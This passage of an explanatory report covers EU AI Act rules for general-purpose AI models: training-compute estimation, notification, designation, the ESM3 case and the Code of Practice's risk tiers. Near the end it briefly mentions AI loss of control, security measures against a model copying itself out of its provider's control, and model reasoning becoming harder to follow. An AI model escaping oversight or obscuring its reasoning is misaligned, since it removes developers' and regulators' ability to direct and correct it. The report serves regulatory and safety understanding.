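where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. About two of them happen in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four in the backward pass, when the training software works out how to adjust each parameter.

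Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Repeated text counts toward D each time the model is trained on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, the developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion tokens.

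Generating text needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × P × D FLOP. Suppose that 3 trillion of the 70-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens are private synthetic data, and that the company used another model of the same size to write 30 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Writing them took 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This brings the model's total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. If the company counted only the tokens it kept, it would get 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was well below the threshold.

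### Estimating from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they run, in seconds. H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak they reach. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second run for 30 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

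Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and the share of time lost this way varies from run to run. At 38% utilisation, the same 10,000 chips would perform 9.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The European Commission assumes 50% in two of its examples.

The Commission counts all operations equally, however many bits each number has. Many AI chips perform more operations per second at lower precision, so a provider that trains in an 8-bit format has to use the chip's peak speed for that format. If the provider reads utilisation from the chips' own counters, the reading will include operations repeated to save memory, which the provider may subtract.

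Providers can choose either method. The architecture formula is easier for a single dense model, especially before training starts, because the provider has already decided how many parameters and tokens to use. The hardware method suits complicated training with many stages because it doesn't require modelling each step. When both methods are possible, their estimates should roughly agree. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, the European Commission's draft gave 1.98 × 10^22 FLOP using the architecture formula and about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP using the hardware method.

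### What the 30% margin does to a borderline case

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The draft had allowed only 5% for approximations. The Commission widened the margin because precise figures can be hard to get, for example before training is complete. Providers must still document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty.

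For the run with 10,000 chips, a reported figure of 1.04 × 10^25 means that the true figure could be from 7.3 × 10^24 to 1.35 × 10^25. The provider can't use the lower end of that range to avoid the rules, because under the guidelines it should compare the estimate itself with the threshold, and this estimate is above the threshold.

The margin matters more when the estimate is too low. Before training, a provider might expect only 31% utilisation and estimate 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold but within the permitted 30% of the compute the run will actually use. If 31% was its honest best judgement, the provider can begin training without notifying the Commission. Once it finds that the chips run at 40%, its forecast rises above 10^25 FLOP and the duty to notify begins.

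Allowing for a 30% error, a model is under the 10^25 threshold if its estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24, and over it if the estimate is above 1.43 × 10^25. The models with 70 and 400 billion parameters, at 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25, are both outside this uncertain range, so the margin doesn't affect their classification. A provider whose estimate is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 should measure utilisation early in the run and update its forecast.

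The Commission wants figures in notifications rounded to two significant figures, so the provider of the borderline model would report 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That looks like exactly 10^25, and the threshold applies only above that amount.

### When a company modifies someone else's model

When a company trains an existing model further, the European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new GPAI model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

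If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a GPAI model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

| Original model | The modifier becomes a provider above | Equivalent further training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 trillion tokens |
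| 400 billion parameters, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 trillion tokens |
| 400 billion parameters, compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 70 billion parameters, compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 79 billion tokens |

The first two rows have the same token count because compute grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. If both original models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, a third is 5 trillion for either. The Commission made the test relative so that it applies equally to small and large models.

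If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute, the limit for the 70-billion-parameter model falls from 5 trillion tokens to 79 billion. The modifier should therefore ask the original provider for the figure, or estimate it from published parameter and token counts.

Ordinary fine-tuning is far below any of these limits. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of legal documents takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the original training compute. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning and adaptation will not make a developer a provider.

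A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties under Article 53, but only for the modification. It has to document its changes and new training data, not how the original model was built. If the original was a GPAI model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the modifier also has to notify the Commission and meet the duties in Article 55.

If a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it may be unclear which company modified it. The Commission decides case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

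Compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's risk. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that modest further development of a very capable model can alter its capabilities substantially. A few thousand training examples may be enough to weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the one-third limit. The Commission could treat that as a significant change in systemic risk under its underlying test, but no one would notice the change from the compute figure.

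### Where counting goes wrong

*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben and colleagues, notes that there is no standard way to measure compute across different architectures and training methods. It also warns that any definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose. Some of the problems are honest mistakes, but a company could also exploit gaps deliberately.

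**Sparse models** make the architecture formula unreliable. A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of parameters but uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, which is below the threshold, and 6.0 × 10^25 with all the parameters, which is above it. The European Commission's draft guidelines defined P as the parameters active in each forward pass. The final guidelines define it as the total number of parameters, but they recommend the formula only for some dense models. The provider of a sparse model should therefore count active parameters or use the hardware method.

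The training compute of a **merged model** includes the compute used to train all of its parts. If a company merges two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold although neither part was.

For **distilled models**, by contrast, the compute used to train the larger model does not count. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 1 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens on which a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model. The company counts 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training the smaller model and, if it keeps the generated data private, 8 × 10^23 FLOP for generating it, which makes a total of 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the larger model's training counted as well, the total would be 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

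Casper and colleagues call this gap the distillation loophole and would close it by counting the larger model's training compute. They had read the Commission's draft as doing so, but the final guidelines explicitly exclude that compute. There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. If the larger model's compute always counted, a weak model with 1 billion parameters would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities just because it was distilled from a large one. But the exclusion leaves the Commission to find and designate the distilled models that are highly capable.

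**Publishing synthetic data** may also lower the count. Compute used to generate publicly accessible data is exempt, and the guidelines do not limit this exemption to data published by others. The company that generated 30 trillion tokens could argue that releasing the data brings its total back down to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues agree that free public resources should not count, but suggest that regulators could still include anything the developer itself released within, for example, the six months before development began.

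**Splitting a run between companies** can leave nobody responsible. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Under the draft guidelines, the second company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure. The Commission left that rule out of the final version.

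The result changes if the second company works on behalf of the first, because its compute then counts toward the first company's total. The coordinator of a consortium is usually its provider. Casper and colleagues recommend treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, though they accept that this misses companies without a formal agreement.

Casper and colleagues also disagree with the Commission about safety work and abandoned work. They would let developers leave out any activity that only reduces risk to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission exempts safety testing but counts this kind of training because it updates the model's parameters. But Casper and colleagues would include abandoned branches of a project, because a developer could otherwise leave much of its work out of the total.

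They propose resolving the remaining grey areas with an itemised account that an auditor can check. The developer would describe the purpose of each activity, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. The Commission asks for less, but a provider near the threshold would benefit from keeping such an account because it may have to explain years later why it left something out.

### Checking the figures providers report

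Nearly all of these numbers come from the provider, and outsiders can often make only a rough guess. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at the 10^23 FLOP level and another 126 that might be above it.

The simplest check that Erben and colleagues propose is to require estimates by both methods and compare them. Suppose a provider reports 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It also reports 10,000 chips running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office could then ask the provider to explain the difference. The explanation might be innocent, such as a long series of evaluations, or the provider might have forgotten to count its synthetic data. However, a provider that invents both sets of figures can easily make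 them match.

Erben and colleagues would therefore also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check doesn't depend on the provider's honesty about its hardware. But distillation or better training methods could equally explain a good result, so it can justify an investigation but can't prove that the reported figure is false.

Independent evidence has to come from the hardware or the people who run it. Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms for feasibility in April 2026, including these:

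| Mechanism | What it could show | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Types of chip and chip-hours a customer used | Usable now |
| Site inspections | Which hardware is present | Usable now, but labour-intensive |
| Power monitoring | Rough scale of computing at a site | Usable now for coarse detection |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if operators cooperate |
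| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting large amounts of compute | Near-term |
| Meters built into chips | Number of operations performed | Needs research and development |
| Cryptographic proof of training | That a particular training process produced a particular model | Needs research and development |

Cloud records are the most useful of these in the short term, because cloud providers already collect them for billing. They don't cover a company's own data centres, and they are hard to add up when a developer rents from several suppliers. A record may also show a million chip-hours without showing how many went into training and how many into safety tests, so it can't establish how much of the compute counts. Erben and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand these records, and that cloud companies may refuse to share them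 to protect client confidentiality.

Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against developers who disguise their jobs. Power use is also an imperfect indicator of training, since a climate simulation can draw as much electricity.

Meters inside the chips would give the most direct count of operations. Nvidia's H100 has such counters, but their designers built them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if chip companies had started developing them this spring, they would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034.

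In the meantime, developers could make their records harder to alter. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes digitally signed statements that tie a released model file to details of its training run, such as the type of chip, the start and end times and a checksum of the logs. An auditor can use the signature to confirm that the record belongs to the model and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but still has to trust that the record was true when the developer signed it.

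*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster of AI chips, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how the developer used the chips. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could also show mathematically that it trained a model in a certain way, without revealing the data or the weights. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds this substantially harder for training than for running a finished model, and researchers are still trying to get beyond very small training runs.

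These methods mostly test figures that a provider has already declared, and the fingerprinting proposal is not designed to prevent training on undeclared hardware. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners, and require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements, because much of the hardware is outside the EU. They also suggest a protected channel for whistleblowers, which needs no new technology. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has now launched a whistleblower tool.

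## Notifying the Commission, contesting the classification and designating other models

Once a provider has estimated its training compute, Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act set out a series of decisions:

1. The provider checks whether the model has passed 10^25 FLOP or is going to. If so, it must notify the Commission.
2. The provider chooses whether to argue in the notification that the model doesn't belong among GPAI models with systemic risk.
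3. The Commission accepts or rejects that argument.
4. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission decides whether to designate it anyway.
5. The provider of a designated model can later ask the Commission to reassess it.

### When the two-week clock starts

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first.

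Notification is usually due before a model reaches the compute threshold, because the European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins, and an estimate above the threshold starts the two-week notification period. If a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, starting in April, its notification is due by 15 March.

The notification period can also start during a training run. If the company running 10,000 chips for 30 days finds on day 10 that its compute forecast has risen from 8.0 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, it has until day 24 to notify, six days before the run ends.

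The Act and the guidelines differ on how certain the provider has to be that a model will cross the threshold. Article 52 refers to what is "known", while under the guidelines early notification may be required if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross. Suppose a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and may add a round of reinforcement learning that would take the total past 10^25. It doesn't know that the model will cross the threshold, but it can arguably foresee that this is reasonably likely. Notifying is the safer choice, because the notification is short and failing to send one can lead to a fine.

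Article 52 and the European Commission's guidance differ more on efficient models. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, and compute is only one way to establish those capabilities. Read literally, it would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best models in the world. But the Commission tells providers that it doesn't expect them to notify a model below 10^25 FLOP unless it has designated the model.

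A new product name doesn't necessarily require a new notification, because the Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as the same model. For the same reason, if the original version reached the market before 2 August 2025, a version released today may have until August 2027 to comply, which is the deadline for older models.

### What the notification contains

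The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The European Commission takes this to mean, in particular, the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Providers send the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform that the Commission requires for documents related to their duties. If a provider has an authorised representative in the EU, the representative can submit it.

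The notification doesn't have to contain safety test results or a risk assessment, which would often be impossible before training.

### Arguing that the model is not at the frontier

A provider can contest the presumption created by the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Under Article 52(2), it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, doesn't present systemic risks.

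A provider's most promising argument against classification is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Systemic risks are by definition specific to such capabilities, so a model without them is not a model with systemic risk. The provider must produce the evidence, and the European Commission will assess whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. An argument that only raises some doubt would probably fail.

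The Commission wants to see what the provider knows about the model's actual or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. Before training, those results have to be forecasts. A provider can make them with a scaling analysis, in which it trains smaller versions, measures how their scores rise with compute and extends the trend to the full model. The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit other information that bears on capability:

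- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples;
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and which training techniques it used;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- the tools the model is expected to use and how much text it can take in at once.

Forecasts of performance are weak evidence here, since compute predicts average performance only roughly and performance on single tasks hardly at all. The European Commission partly addresses this by saying it may consider new information that a provider submits after the notification. But Article 52 provides for arguments submitted "with its notification", so a sensible provider would set out its argument then, using forecasts, and send measured results when training ends.

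The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP while the largest run in the world uses 6.4 × 10^26, about 50 times as much. If the model also scores far below the leading models on a broad set of benchmarks, the company has a good case for contesting the classification. A company that used 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have a much weaker case.

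Contesting the presumption could therefore partly compensate for an outdated threshold, one model at a time. But the Act describes a successful challenge as exceptional, and the guidelines leave official benchmarks for high-impact capabilities to future delegated acts. If frontier compute keeps growing, more ordinary models will cross 10^25 FLOP, and each provider will have to show that its model lacks high-impact capabilities without knowing what score would be low enough. Raising the threshold would resolve many of these cases at once.

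A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The European Commission interprets this option narrowly and doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. If a model can help someone write dangerous malware but a filter blocks most such requests, the Commission considers that the risk remains and that the provider must keep managing it, though the filter can count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk.

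### What happens while the Commission decides

Submitting an argument against classification doesn't suspend any duties, and the Article 55 duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a provider with a strong argument may still have to do much of the work those duties require before the Commission responds.

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's argument, it first sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and has a right to see the Commission's file, within the limits of confidentiality. The Commission has to give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the argument.

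If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the heavier duties end when it informs the provider. This isn't retroactive, so the provider could still have to answer for failing to report a serious incident the month before. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it becomes known that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. For example, a provider that succeeded because its model scored poorly at programming would probably have to notify again if later training made the model excellent at it. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model separately on other grounds.

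### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a GPAI model that has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It has to take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. Besides the measures of size, data and compute, they include:

- the model's inputs and outputs, including specific types such as biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art threshold for high-impact capabilities in each kind;
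- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, and its number of registered end users.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for an "overall assessment" of the seven criteria. The Act gives them no weights, and a model doesn't have to meet all of them. The presumption for models with at least 10,000 business users covers only one criterion. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents.

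This flexibility lets the Commission respond to models that legislators didn't foresee, but it makes designation hard to predict. Hacker and colleagues object that the annex, although broader than the compute threshold, still depends on a definition of systemic risk that concerns only the most advanced models. The word "impact" gives the Commission some basis for designating a widely used model of moderate ability, but a provider could reply that the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities.

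The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if the provider failed to notify it. The date on which the duties begin then depends on why the Commission acted:

| Situation | When the heavier duties begin | How they can end |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed 10^25 FLOP and the provider notified | When the model passed the threshold | The Commission accepts the provider's arguments |
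| The model passed 10^25 FLOP, the provider didn't notify and the Commission designated it | When the model passed the threshold, even if the Commission found out much later | Article 52(5) offers no reassessment for this case |
| The Commission designated a model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | The Commission reassesses the model and withdraws the designation |

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation once six months have passed since the decision. It has to give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the provider can ask from 1 September. If the Commission then confirms the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to carry out a full reassessment.

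The most likely new reason is that the best models have improved and the designated model no longer compares with them. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start can't use this procedure to repeat its old arguments, and would have to challenge the decision in the EU courts.

### The scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, ten months after the Act's duties for models began to apply.

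The members serve renewable two-year terms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), at least four-fifths of them must be nationals of the EU or of the associated countries in the European Economic Area, with no more than three from any one of those countries. They can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. The European Commission lists Yoshua Bengio among them, along with Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities with benchmarks. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

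According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a GPAI model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give reasons.

More than half of the members, at least 31 of 60, must support an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to process it, starting once the office has all the information it asks for. It can request documents from the provider, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. It can also close the alert without doing any of these. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model, but the alert alone doesn't designate it.

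The panel cannot demand information from a company directly. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request it if at least a third of the members (20 of 60) support this. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task can see it.

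Members can start preparing an alert at any time, but the European Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects that a little-known model is unusually capable would therefore have to investigate it unpaid, probably using public evidence, and persuade 30 colleagues. This makes the panel better suited to assessing models that already worry people than to finding ones nobody has noticed. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

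### Could the Commission designate ESM3?

ESM3 is EvolutionaryScale's family of AI models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The models have 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the company offers the others only through an API with safety filters.

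With about 10^24 FLOP of training compute, ESM3 is a factor of ten below the threshold, so only a designation could make it a model with systemic risk. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, set out how the Commission could justify one. Their argument has four premises:

1. **ESM3 is a GPAI model.** It performs several distinct tasks, such as generating new proteins, predicting structures and labelling functions, and other software can build on it. It also has more than the billion parameters that recital 98 of the Act takes as a sign of generality.
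2. **ESM3 could contribute to a systemic risk.** Recital 110 of the Act includes lower barriers to developing weapons among the risks. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier.
3. **Its capabilities are comparable to the frontier.** Published research presents ESM3 as a leading model for protein design, and Annex XIII names biological sequences as a relevant type of input and output.
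4. **The Commission can designate a GPAI model below the compute threshold** if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The last premise is the law. The others are open to dispute, and the weakest is the claim that ESM3 is general-purpose. ESM3 doesn't generate language or turn text into images or video, so it doesn't meet the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. The guidelines also exclude models that can only simulate weather or physical systems, however much compute their developers used, and a protein model looks similar.

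Qureshi and colleagues reply that the guidelines aren't binding and that a model can be general within one field. The guidelines do allow for exceptional models that are general without meeting the rule of thumb, but ESM3's tasks all concern proteins. If performing several tasks within one field were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and temperature might qualify too, and the category would lose much of its meaning.

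The mention of biological sequences in Annex XIII doesn't solve this problem. The annex helps the Commission assess a model that is already a GPAI model, so it can't turn a specialised model into one. Legislators may have had protein models in mind, but the wording also covers a general chatbot that can read and write genetic sequences.

The compute figure also seems wrong. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the version with 1.4 billion parameters, which they say was trained on 771 billion tokens. The architecture formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass over that data, so reaching their figure would have taken about 165 passes. The figure more likely belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the smaller, downloadable version, which they chose because it is the easiest for an attacker to obtain, is probably also below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for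 GPAI models.

Whether ESM3 matches the frontier depends on which models the Commission compares it with. It may be among the best models for proteins, but it can't write a program or answer a legal question, so it doesn't match the most advanced general models. Annex XIII strengthens the case for designating ESM3 because the annex refers to a separate state-of-the-art threshold for each kind of input and output.

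The evidence on weapons is uncertain. An attack requires success at every step, so small improvements can compound. If each of seven steps had a 50% chance of success, the attack would succeed about 0.8% of the time. Raising four of those chances to 60% would double that to 1.6%. However, Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on ESM3's documentation and their own judgement, without experiments. Their model also treats obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step, although these remain major obstacles. They cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk, as well as some who disagree.

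Despite the title of their paper, Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy but would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines too, for example by accepting a model as general-purpose if it is general within a specialised field. Legislators could also amend Article 51 so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. Outside the Act, they suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) or covering them in the proposed European Biotech Act.

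A designation under the current guidelines would be easy to challenge, because the Commission would be contradicting its own published interpretation of the law. Amending Article 51 would take longer but would address the actual problem, that a specialised model can be dangerous. After either step, people would still have the copies of the smallest version that they have already downloaded.

### What the public record shows

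Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of GPAI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It sets no date for the first list.

As of early December 2026, no public record has been found of the list of models required by Article 52, of any designation or of a successful challenge to the presumption. The European Commission's page on Article 52 sets out the duty to publish the list but does not link to one. The Commission's page on the scientific panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert. The Commission may have made decisions that are not public, since Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models but not each decision.

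A first list might be short, because the deadline for older models is still to come. But without a list, a company that builds on a model has to rely on the provider to say whether the heavier duties apply. Outside researchers who estimate that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP also can't tell whether its provider has notified the Commission, won an exemption or ignored the rules.

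## Setting capability tiers and writing the safety reports

Once a model is over the compute threshold, its provider has to work out how dangerous it is and which safeguards it needs. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but doesn't give a method. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets one out in its Safety and Security chapter, which contains ten commitments for providers that sign it.

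Once compute brings a model into scope, the chapter uses systemic risk tiers to determine its safeguards. A systemic risk tier is a level of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. Each provider defines its own tiers in advance, although the compute threshold is the same for every provider. For example, a model that can write only simple malware might need ordinary filters, while one that can break into a bank's network unaided might need identity checks on its users.

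A signatory goes through a full cycle at least once before it releases a model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could cause.
2. It analyses each of them.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using its tiers and other criteria.
4. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

Between full cycles, the provider runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen and justified, such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or giving the model a new tool.

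### Identifying the risks

Signatories have to assess four specified risks for every model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.** The model could make an attack or accident much easier to cause, or more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
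- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks, first by listing what the model could contribute to under five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to the environment and concentration of power. The provider then considers where each risk might come from, such as an ability like long-term planning, a tendency like discriminatory bias, or a circumstance like a very large number of users.

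A risk stays on the list only if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes being specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues object that the four specified risks mention fundamental rights only in a limited way, under manipulation. The wider search doesn't fully solve this problem. A provider could list discrimination as a possible risk and then drop it as not specific to high-impact capabilities, because much weaker models also discriminate.

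### Analysing them

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm could happen. A cyber scenario might begin with a small criminal group that uses the model to find flaws in hospital software and end with several hospitals unable to admit patients. The provider collects evidence on each stage, including past incidents, expert interviews and the abilities of competing models. It also tests the model, usually with help from external evaluators.

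The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number, such as a 1–2% chance of damage within a certain range, or as a word, such as "moderate". Samwald and colleagues allow either kind of estimate, so two companies can report a "moderate" risk and mean different things.

### Tiers, margins and the decision to proceed

Tiers must describe model capabilities, though they can also take account of a model's tendencies or of risk estimates. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider therefore always has a next tier that it defined before seeing a model reach it.

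All four specified risks need tiers. For any other risk, the provider can use different acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit it.

The provider has to explain in advance how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this method keeps the risks acceptable. Reaching a tier doesn't automatically make a model unacceptable, but under a typical rule the model would need the safeguards for that tier.

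The provider must also leave a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and attackers may get round the safeguards. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin.

If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, the provider has to fix this before it proceeds. It may have to delay the release, restrict access or withdraw a model that is already on the market. The same rule applies to development and internal use, so a bad result halfway through training can require new safeguards before training continues.

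Safeguards come in two main kinds. Safety mitigations limit what a model does for its users, for example by filtering requests or giving only vetted customers access to some functions. Security mitigations stop people from stealing the model and stop the model from copying itself out of the provider's control. Each provider sets a security goal, in which it names the attackers it must withstand. These include at least insiders and an outside team roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download.

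### What the Framework must contain

The Safety and Security Framework covers the company's risk management across all its models in scope. It gives a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, and it must include:

- the trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons;
- the tiers and other acceptance criteria, with reasons, and how the company uses them;
- the safeguards that the company would need once a model reaches each tier;
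- forecasts of when it will have a model in a higher tier;
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed;
- who is responsible for managing systemic risk;
- how the company updates the Framework.

METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a free template based mainly on the chapter. It has placeholder sections for tier forecasts and other parts a provider could easily forget. METR warns that the template may not fully follow the Code, so a provider should check its draft against the Code itself.

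### What the Model Report must contain

The Model Report applies the Framework to one model, or to several if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. Its central part is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to proceed.

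The rest of the report gives the AI Office the material to check this argument:

- a description of the model, how the company developed it, how people are likely to use it and how it should behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message);
- the risk estimates, with a comparison of the risk with safeguards and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities;
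- all relevant test results and methods, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test;
- the safety and security mitigations, including the limits of the safety mitigations;
- available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
- anything that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient training method or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

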